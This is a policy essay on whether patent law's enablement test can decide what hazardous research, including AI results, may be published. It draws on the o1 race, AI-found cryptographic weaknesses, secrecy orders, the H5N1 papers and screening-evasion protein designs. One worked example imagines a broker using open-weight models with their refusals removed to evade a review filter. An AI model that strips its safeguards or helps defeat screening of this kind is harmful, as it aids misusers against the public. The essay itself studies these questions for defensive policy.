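People can also benefit from learning only that somebody has achieved a result. The British laboratories that Collins studied in 1971 could not build a TEA laser from the published articles, but they knew that a Canadian laboratory had a working one. When their first attempts failed, they had good reason to try again.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the most important information anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" toward it. The figure was obviously a guess, and the bomb is a poor test of it because the Soviet Union also had detailed information from spies before its first test in 1949. But if Wiener was even roughly right, an announcement that doesn't enable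 anyone to reproduce a result could still aid misuse.

### Why it helps to know that a result is possible

Anyone deciding whether to look for a result has to consider that it may not exist. Let q be a group's estimate of the probability that the result is attainable, f the chance that a search would find it if so, V the value of success to the group, and c the cost of the search. The search is worth its cost if

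q × f × V > c

Suppose V is $50 million, f is 20% and c is $2 million. The search is worthwhile only if q is above 20%, so a criminal group that puts q at 5% won't try. If a credible laboratory announces that it has the result, q rises to nearly 100%, and the $2 million search has an expected value of about $10 million. The group's chance of success goes from zero to 20%, although it has learned nothing about the method. That is a large uplift, but well below the 50% that counted as enabling in the earlier example.

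A hint about which approach to try can matter just as much. If ten approaches are equally plausible, each costs $2 million to explore and only one works, a group that tries them in random order will spend $11 million on average. A group that learns the right approach from the announcement will spend $2 million. A few words about the approach may therefore help a capable group more than several pages about a step it could have worked out itself.

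### Why patent law gives announcements so little weight

In patent law, an earlier disclosure can anticipate a claim only if it is enabling, so announcing a result without the method is not enough. In *In re Wiggins* (1973), for example, the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held that merely naming a compound in an earlier article did not describe it. Publications are presumed to be enabling, but the patent owner could rebut that presumption by pointing out that the announcement contains no method.

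Under the enablement test, the skilled person always wants to make the invention work, so information that affects only the decision to try makes no difference. Real groups have limited money and other uses for it, so the decision to try can matter more to them than any detail of the method.

The law on obviousness comes closer to recognising that an announced result can encourage other researchers even without the method. To prove in a US court that an invention was obvious, a challenger usually has to show that a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success. The Federal Circuit held in *Symbol Technologies v. Opticon* (1991) that a document can count as prior art for obviousness even if it does not teach a skilled person how to make what it describes. A court could therefore take into account that an announcement had given people grounds for optimism. Reviewers who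 borrowed only the enablement test would miss this effect.

### OpenAI's o1 and the open models that followed

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good answers. Its published graphs showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. But OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

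DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Alibaba released the weights of another, QwQ-32B-Preview, about a week later. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for the finished o1.

OpenAI's post left out nearly everything needed to repeat the training. Readers learned that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, but they had to find the method themselves, and many guessed wrongly. Some suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported that neither idea worked well when it tried them, and it succeeded mostly by rewarding correct final answers.

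It is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed to R1. DeepSeek's report credited o1 as the first to show the gains from longer reasoning, and the timing suggests rivals were paying attention. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Reuters had also reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project, so rivals had some warning. Mark Chen of OpenAI said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

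Rivals could also use o1 once it was on sale, which gave them more than an announcement alone would have. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek would probably have tried reinforcement learning for reasoning anyway, and the announcement may mainly have persuaded it and others to commit more people and compute sooner. That might have saved them a few months, but the effect can't be measured without a comparison group that hadn't heard of o1, and none exists.

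### From the lattice papers to the joint statement

In November 2026 rumours spread that AI companies had found ways to break widely used encryption. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were holding back major cryptographic results, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA encryption had been broken.

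On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. One paper described a new quantum attack on the problems behind those standards, and the other three supported the security of lattice methods. Anthropic released full proofs, including versions that a computer can check. It had first shown drafts to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The panel said the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with more than 300 digits, even against the weakest version of the standards (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

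The lattice papers therefore gave readers a complete method that nobody could use to break anything. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, published earlier that day, Schneier (2026) had distinguished a publishable result from one that breaks real traffic. A reviewer applying the enablement test for misuse would clear the papers because they do not enable the hazardous capability, which is breaking encryption.

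Results announced without the method may still encourage people to look further. Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards rely on. The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, though it is an open question whether they could ever make it practical.

The US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, issued a very different kind of disclosure on December 2. The NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named no company or algorithm. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade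 after private warnings from frontier AI companies* that the agency also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public, so readers could not tell whether it meant the lattice papers.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts this with the NSA's notice, which referred to "a significant threat". The NSA used that phrase about the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computing, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

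On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the notice referred to their work. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

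Nobody could carry out an attack after reading the announcement. But rivals learned that such weaknesses exist and that two companies had found them separately, which makes it less likely that the discovery took rare luck. The companies did not say why they withheld the timelines, but doing so would make sense if they were worried about encouraging rivals, because the dates might have shown how capable a model needed to be.

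They did have a good reason to announce something. Replacing encryption is expensive, and the people who run banks and websites have to decide whether it is worth doing now, much as an attacker has to decide whether to begin a search. These defenders can install the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so an announcement without a method is unusually useful to them. If no replacement existed, they would need to know much more about the weakness to protect themselves.

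### Disclosure or delay

Some cryptographers wanted the companies to publish so that independent experts could analyse the findings. Bruce Schneier was among them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story. He expected other researchers to reproduce the findings soon with less restricted AI, and thought some might already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, also saw signs that others could reproduce the work with existing AI, but he thought temporary secrecy could give defenders time and reduce the harm.

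Both men think the secret may not last, so they mostly disagree about whether a short delay is worthwhile. That depends on how quickly defenders can move their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. Open-weight models, which Mantell and Stewart put about half a year behind in cybersecurity, may take more than six months to match the unreleased models that found the weaknesses. Keeping the secret until the middle of 2027 would help organisations that move quickly but might not give the rest enough time.

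Delaying publication of the method also helps protect encrypted files that have already been stolen. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Owners can't apply new encryption to a thief's copy, but they benefit from each month the method stays secret while the information is still sensitive.

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't check the companies' assurances or tell which systems most need replacing. The companies could name the affected algorithms and still withhold the attacks. This would help defenders set priorities, but it would also show attackers where to look. An enablement test would allow the companies to name only the algorithms, say nothing, or make the statement they made, so it doesn't help in choosing among these options.

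### Restricting publication and restricting research

By the time of the joint statement, people were also arguing about whether to limit the research itself. Grubbs (2026) recounts in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* a Financial Times report of December 4 that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptographic work and confine any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users could do. The NSA denied wanting to slow technological progress.

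On December 8 Anthropic announced safeguards against using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The safeguards apply to all customers, including those it has vetted for security work, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might block some legitimate mathematics. It expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on cryptographers, because they are a tiny share of users.

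Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. In the short term, engineers would lose tools they need to identify vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers get none. Over time, some academics would move abroad or join AI companies and work in secret.

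*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes a similar case from history. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let it read messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the government eventually abandoned the chip. If the government had been able to stop outsiders from examining the chip, it might have deployed the flawed design.

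Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in the same statement that withheld their methods. These positions are compatible, since someone can want a company to keep an attack secret and also want academics to be free to look for it. Castro likewise defends both open research and responsible disclosure.

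Enablement can help only with decisions about publication, because the test is applied to a disclosure. Even a secrecy order, which lets the US government stop a patent applicant from disclosing an invention, comes after the inventor has done the work. A ban on research has to rely on a prediction of what people will find, and it prevents defensive discoveries along with dangerous ones. The case for a ban would have to be much stronger than the case for withholding a particular result.

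### Proving a result without revealing it

Outsiders had to take the December 5 statement on trust. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle have convinced them that the claim was true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985.

A common illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who suspects that they are the same colour. The friend hides both balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours always knows whether the friend swapped them, whereas someone bluffing guesses right only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of a successful bluff is about one in a million. The friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

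Google used a proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies, and estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of such a computer. They published the estimate and a zero-knowledge proof that they had the quantum programs behind it, but withheld the programs. The security firm Trail of Bits then found bugs in the proof software that let the firm "prove" a better result it did not have. The bugs did not affect Google's estimate, but they show that flaws in the checking software can make such a proof unreliable.

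A much simpler attempt to show knowledge without revealing it failed during the November rumours. Mowshowitz recounts that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, and on November 29 posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and people can publish one to show later that they already had the text. But Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anybody could test possible titles until one produced the same code. Someone revealed the title the next morning. Even a secure hash would have shown only that Hoskinson knew the title.

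A zero-knowledge proof keeps the method secret but gives rivals stronger evidence that the result is possible. A rival who gives an unsupported claim a 60% chance of being true would raise that to nearly 100% after checking a sound proof. A public proof therefore makes most sense when defenders are refusing to act because they doubt the claim.

A private proof may be better. In the example with the balls, a recording of the proof would convince nobody else, because the two people could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A company could similarly convince a browser maker or a bank that a weakness is real without giving them anything that would prove it to others. The bank could still tell rivals about the weakness, but they would have to take its word for it.

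### How much an enablement threshold misses

A reviewer who relied on enablement would approve almost every announcement that omits the method, including one that sets off a race to reproduce the result. Such announcements are therefore another counterexample to the strict reading of premise 1.

The gap matters most when the likely misusers are capable. An announcement is of little use to people who have almost no chance of finding the result themselves, so f limits how much they can gain. The aftermath of o1 fits this pattern. The first strong open reasoning models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had skilled staff and plenty of compute. After DeepSeek published its method, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the central effect in less than a week for about $30, using a small model that played a number game. The published method helped far more people than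 the announcement, which seems to have helped a few strong groups.

The enablement threshold probably misses little when the hazard mainly involves unskilled misusers, but it could miss a great deal when the main worry is a state or a well-funded group, especially if most experts had thought the result impossible or not worth looking for. In those cases, announcing the result might bring the harm forward by months or years.

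AI agents could make this gap smaller or larger. If they cut the cost of the search in the earlier example from $2 million to $20,000, the group would find it worthwhile at any q above 0.2%, and would have tried it without an announcement. But agents also raise f for weaker groups, some of which could then use an announcement. And as long as people have more ideas than they can test, knowing which ones work will be valuable.

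Uplift includes this effect in principle, since the group's chance of success rose from zero to 20%. In practice, reviewers would have to guess what misusers believed before the announcement and how much they would spend after it. Reviewers should at least consider the announcement separately from the method, and ask whether it would lead a capable misuser to begin a search they would not otherwise have made. Even if it would, reviewers may have to allow the announcement, because defenders may need the same information to justify replacing a vulnerable system.

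## Rules that already restrict dangerous disclosures

A rule for hazardous research would use patent law's enablement test to set the maximum that researchers may disclose, rather than the minimum that an inventor must disclose.

Patent law treats enablement as a minimum, so an applicant who is unsure about meeting it adds another worked example. If the same test set a maximum for hazardous AI research, a researcher who wanted to publish as much as possible would remove just enough detail to fail it, perhaps a single step. A determined reader or the next group to publish on the subject may be able to fill a gap that small.

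No public document could satisfy both rules, because a description of a hazardous invention detailed enough to earn a patent would disclose more than the hazard rule allows. US patent law has dealt with this conflict for more than a century. Inventors must still include the dangerous steps in the specification, and the government keeps the whole document secret. The government's test for secrecy does not mention enablement.

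### Secrecy orders on patents

*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces the first US secrecy orders to the First World War. It attributes them to the enablement requirement, since a patent that taught the public how to make a weapon would also teach the enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the system into peacetime.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the patent office to show an application to the defence agencies if publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If an agency concludes that publication "would be" detrimental, the office must order secrecy. When the government has a property interest in the invention, "might" is enough for the order. The law doesn't require anyone to find that a reader could carry out the invention or would gain anything from reading about it,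 so an application too vague to earn a patent could still receive a secrecy order.

In practice, the screening begins with the subject. Nestor describes a review list from 1971, the most recent one publicly available in full. It included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

The patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It had imposed 356 of them that year, up from 125 the year before, and 145 of the new ones were export-control orders. The federation's *Invention Secrecy* describes the mildest orders as export bans that still let the applicant disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. In *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a more recent but less official total of 6,543 and says that 18 of the orders from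 fiscal 2025 applied to private inventors.

A secrecy order lasts a year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the agency that requested it says the national interest still requires secrecy. An inventor who violates an order can be imprisoned for up to two years. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but has trouble arguing against a decision whose reasons may be secret.

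The system also has a large gap, because it reaches only people who apply for patents. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened the gap by giving inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before they file. An AI researcher who posts a paper online and never applies for a patent does not go through the screening.

### Inventions useful only in atomic weapons

Congress treats atomic weapons differently. The U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* denies a patent to any invention "useful solely" for using nuclear material or atomic energy in such a weapon. Because the rule depends on the invention's purpose, a bomb component gets no patent even if its specification is fully enabling, while a device that would also work in a power station may get one.

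Refusing a patent removes a reason to disclose but does not forbid disclosure. A separate part of the atomic energy law forbids disclosing information about the design of nuclear weapons. It treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tried to enforce this rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a magazine planned to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren considered something very like enablement. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it might speed up a medium-sized country's work by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", and he temporarily blocked publication.

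Warren therefore restricted an article that he thought would not enable its readers, because it might save some of them time. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

### Published information and files that are ready to use

US export controls restrict the transfer of listed technology and software to other countries and to foreign nationals. They exempt most unclassified information that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting information on a website counts as publishing it. A researcher might therefore need a licence to email a controlled design to one colleague abroad but not to post it online for anyone to read.

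This exemption can make it legally simpler to publish everything than to use managed access. If a researcher gives sensitive details only to vetted people who promise not to share them, the details do not count as published, so sending them to a vetted person abroad may require a licence.

The Commerce Department kept the exemption in a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some very large models. The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

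Firearms are an exception. Since 2020, a file for producing a gun, or its frame or receiver, has remained under export control even after someone posts it online, if it is "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool", a 3D printer or similar equipment. Drawings in a book are exempt. A skilled machinist could make the gun from either, so the rule depends on whether the reader needs that skill, not on what a skilled person could do. The distinction between releasing a model's weights and describing how to train it is similar.

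US officials drew a similar line for encryption in the 1990s. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the source code of encryption programs, but not a disk with the same code. In 1997, volunteers outside the United States put a great deal of labour into scanning the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and turning it back into working software. AI agents would now shorten such work, so a rule based on how ready the material is to use protects less than it did.

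On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

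Like the American rules, the Chinese draft does not control public information. But an American researcher can usually take information out of the controls by publishing it, while a developer under the Chinese draft would apparently need a licence before releasing a listed technology openly. Neither country's restrictions depend on how much a reader could do with the release. China's commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but controlling whole categories of technology also restricts the harmless technologies in them.

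### Teaching with criminal intent

Subsection 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, a person commits this crime only if they intend somebody to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or know that the recipient intends to.

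The subsection covers information about manufacture or use "in whole or in part", so someone who knowingly gives a bomber a single missing step can be guilty. A complete and accurate manual is legal under this subsection if its author has neither the required intent nor the required knowledge.

In 2003 the operator of an anarchist website pleaded guilty under this law after hosting a guide to explosives that someone else had written, and received a one-year sentence. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a copy of the guide on his own site as a protest. Prosecutors did not charge him, although readers could do the same things with his copy.

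Congress made the law depend on intent partly because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Before passing the law, it asked the Department of Justice how far the Constitution protected bomb-making instructions and whether terrorists had used them. In its 1997 report, the department advised that a general ban on such information would face serious constitutional obstacles, but that the government could punish people who supplied it to help someone commit a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department also found that terrorists' "cookbooks" were already easy to obtain.

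| Rule | What the line depends on | Enabling disclosures it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders | An official's opinion about harm to national security | Any that no agency considers harmful |
| Atomic-weapon patents | Whether the invention has any other use | Patents on devices that also have peaceful uses |
| US export exemption | Whether the public can get the information freely | Most unclassified information that anyone has published |
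| US firearm files | Whether a machine can use the file directly | Printed drawings |
| US bomb-making law | The teacher's intent or knowledge | Complete manuals published without criminal intent |
| China's draft | The type of technology and whether it is already public | Methods already in published papers |

A scientist writing for a general audience almost never intends a crime, so a test of intent would clear nearly every hazardous AI paper. Criminal law is therefore a poor model for reviewers, even though its intent test is the easiest of these rules to defend in an American court.

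### Limits on stopping speech in advance

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or forbidding speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, citing a "heavy presumption" against such orders. In an earlier case, it had suggested that the government could stop publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

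Nestor thinks that some secrecy orders would meet the government's burden of justification, but that a private inventor might have a strong case against a particular order. The newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case won even though they had obtained the government's own secrets, and the inventor's information never belonged to the government.

Courts have hardly considered whether secrecy orders on inventions violate the First Amendment, because inventors struggle to get the argument heard. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic made it about an order covering their method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. By then the government had lifted the order, and the court held that they had no continuing injury. Yet while an order is in force, inventors can't freely disclose the invention they want to defend. The Federation of American Scientists records that the couple settled for $63,000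 in December 2015.

Software has somewhat less certain protection than prose. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. Another held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that a court could forbid people to post a program for unlocking films, because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, the government would have more trouble suppressing a paper on a hazardous model than restricting the model's weights. Courts have not settled whether weights, which nobody can read, count as speech.

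These limits apply to the government, but a company, university or journal can decline to publish something by any test it likes, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic methods. In the United States, a publication test borrowed from patent law would therefore mostly have to be voluntary, at least for research the government neither owns nor funds.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

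The clearest trial of a reproducibility line took place in biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The work caused alarm because ordinary H5N1, which people catch from birds, rarely infects them but had killed 52% of the 854 people with recorded infections by 2016, compared with about 2.5% of those infected by the 1918 flu (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

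Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that "could enable replication of the experiments" by people who meant harm.

The board came very close to using the enablement test as an upper limit on disclosure. It based that limit on what a reader who wanted to misuse the research could reproduce. It did not object to the public learning that such a virus was possible, which Fouchier had already announced at a conference in September.

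The board had little evidence about whether anyone could repeat the work from the text. *Restricted science* points out that the board interviewed the lead authors and several influenza experts but not the people who had done the laboratory work. Important facts about the difficulty of the experiments came out only after the recommendation, through the public argument. Some members also lacked the experience with flu viruses to see which details mattered. The need for tacit know-how may have made the papers less useful to a misuser than the board feared, but nobody could have tested this safely, since a successful test would have produced another copy of the virus.

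The recommendation also needed a way to share the details with health officials, who wanted to look for similar changes in wild viruses, and with vaccine researchers. The US government hoped to create a system for giving the full papers to people with a legitimate need.

No system for sharing the withheld details with selected laboratories could be created in time. Such a system would have required decisions about which laboratories in which countries qualified, who would hold the details, and what would happen if a recipient passed them on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought these legal and practical problems were too complicated to solve quickly, and they considered the public-health need urgent. They concluded that leaving the details out of the two papers was not workable, and preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

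In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the important parts of Fouchier's. It found that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods.

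The board applied a reproducibility threshold to the same experiments twice, about four months apart, and reached opposite conclusions. The new drafts made it clearer that the modified viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and they included a fuller account of the public health benefits. Those facts affect how much harm the virus might do and how much good the papers might do, but they don't make the methods harder to follow. An enablement test would therefore leave out most of the board's reasons for changing its mind.

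The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, under European controls intended to stop the spread of biological weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

The American board could only advise. Its first case, in 2005, was a paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, and it unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. A 2012 federal policy let agencies request voluntary redaction of risky research or consider classifying it. However, the policy cited a 1985 presidential directive that keeps "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible, and officials have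 applied that term to most unclassified work in the life sciences.

In 2016 the board wrote that the government had no authority to redact a paper it did not own or control, and that attempts to limit unclassified information to those who needed it had been "to date unsuccessful". Evans and colleagues think governments need some binding powers for extreme cases, because scientists can't see classified information about threats and their careers depend on publishing. They also warn that authoritarian governments routinely cite danger to justify censorship, so any such powers would need independent oversight.

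Lewis and colleagues also see advantages in starting review early. A public fight over whether to release something shows potential misusers which approach experts find most frightening. By the time the board objected to the flu papers, the researchers had finished the work and one of them had described it in public. Reviewers who start earlier can keep the argument quiet and have more time to arrange access.

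### The withheld toxin sequence

In 2013 researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison that bacteria make. They published two papers but withheld only the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed yet. Unlike the flu researchers, they decided on this restriction themselves.

Lewis and colleagues recount that withholding the sequence also kept most other groups from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the first reports about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the original reason for it was partly wrong.

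This doesn't mean the researchers acted unreasonably in 2013. If the first reports had been right, a short delay might have been justified. But reviewers can seldom be sure how dangerous a result is when they first see it, and independent testing is one of the best ways to find out. Withholding the part of a result that enables replication also keeps it from the people who could check the hazard. Promptly sending a sample to two or three competent laboratories would have sacrificed little secrecy and might have settled the matter much sooner.

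### Managed access for protein designs

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, came closer to solving the problem that the flu board had failed to solve. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, without physically making any, and found that some screening software missed many of them.

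The researchers first told the makers of the screening software. Several makers updated their products, which then caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins. The researchers published the general method and results only after these updates.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code from a paper published in *Science*. People who want the material must identify themselves and explain what they will use it for, and experts review the requests. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, and recipients must accept conditions on its use. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its normal rule that authors make their data available.

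This was easier than sharing the flu papers for several reasons. The researchers planned the arrangement themselves, whereas a government board proposed the one for the flu papers after they were submitted. The people who most needed the data were fairly few, and many worked for companies that had already helped with the study. A private organisation could also act without waiting for several governments to settle their policies.

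The public paper may still enable a capable reader. The researchers used openly available design tools, so a skilled person who knows the approach works could probably repeat much of it. IBBIS keeps the data from people who would struggle to produce it themselves, and delays others. Most of the protection against capable misusers came from updating the screening software before publication. A reviewer who looked only at what the paper taught would have missed that update, which probably reduced the danger more than withholding the data did.

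The arrangement is also too recent to judge fully. A good test would be whether honest researchers get the data without long delays and whether IBBIS turns away those it should, but outsiders can easily observe only the first.

### Restricting without a place to send the details

Under Premise 5, researchers would publish results that fall short of enabling and restrict those that enable. Courts and lawmakers have been unwilling to allow all disclosures that fall short. Judge Warren thought that saving a country time was harmful enough, and the bomb-making law covers partial instructions. These examples show why a paper that fails to enable may still need further review when the possible harm is extreme. They do not show that reviewers should restrict ordinary AI papers that give a misuser some help, because both dealt with extreme weapons or criminal intent.

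The flu papers create more trouble for the second half. If the board was right in November 2011 that the details would enable replication, premise 5 required the journals to withhold them. But the journals couldn't keep the details from misusers without also keeping them from the health officials who needed them. They had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody, and an enablement test can't settle that choice because it doesn't compare misusers with health officials.

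The word "restrict" in premise 5 therefore needs a more definite meaning. Where honest readers need the details, it should normally mean managed access through an existing organisation that has agreed to hold the material and can handle requests from abroad. If no such organisation exists, reviewers have to decide whether the harm is grave enough to justify keeping the details from everyone, and for how long. The harm might well be grave enough if the paper describes a method of causing mass deaths that has no defensive use. For a flaw that defenders could fix within weeks if they knew about it, a short delay while they fix it would usually be better.

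Enablement is better than most of the legal tests at limiting censors. An official can call almost anything detrimental to national security, as the inflatable boats on the 1971 list suggest. It would be harder to suppress a paper that was merely embarrassing or politically unwelcome if the official had to specify the harm, describe the likely misuser and explain how the text would let that person succeed. Researchers given those reasons could also rebut them, for instance by showing that a crucial step was missing or that the details had been public for years.

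## A publication test built on enablement, worked through

Reviewers can turn the borrowed test into six questions about a draft:

1. What harmful outcome do they fear, described closely enough to include the misuser's purpose?
2. Who might try to bring it about, and with what training, helpers and AI tools?
3. How much money and time could that actor spend, counting failed attempts, and how far ahead are the reviewers looking?
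4. How likely is the actor to get one working version by then, using the release and everything else that is public?
5. How likely would the actor have been to manage it without the release, given what was known or obvious on a fixed earlier date?
6. If the release includes model weights, what could the actor get the model to do, as released or after adapting it within the same budget?

The named outcome takes the place of a patent's claim, because it defines what the reader has to achieve. Reviewers go through the list once for each actor. They treat a release as enabling if it raises any actor's chance of success from low to high, and they decide what counts as low and high before they read the draft.

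### An invented paper on fake reviews

Suppose a university team has trained a language model to write product reviews that a large online shop's filter fails to catch. The team wants to show that the filter is weak. The paper's reviewers fear that somebody will keep 200 fake reviews of one product on the site for a month.

The reviewers consider two actors, each with 26 weeks. A seller who can't program has $500 and a consumer AI agent. A broker who sells fake reviews has $10,000, a programmer and some open-weight models with the refusals removed. The reviewers look one year ahead and will call a release enabling if it raises either actor from below 20% to at least 50%.

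If the actor can make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the table, each form of release includes the ones above it.

| What the team releases | Cost and time of one attempt | Chance that it works | Seller's chance overall | Broker's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000, 12 weeks | 5% | Can't afford an attempt | 10% (2 attempts) |
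| Announcement | $5,000, 12 weeks | 10% | Can't afford an attempt | 19% (2 attempts) |
| Method | $2,500, 4 weeks | 15% | Can't afford an attempt | 48% (4 attempts) |
| Code | $2,000, 1 week | 27% | Can't afford an attempt | 79% (5 attempts) |
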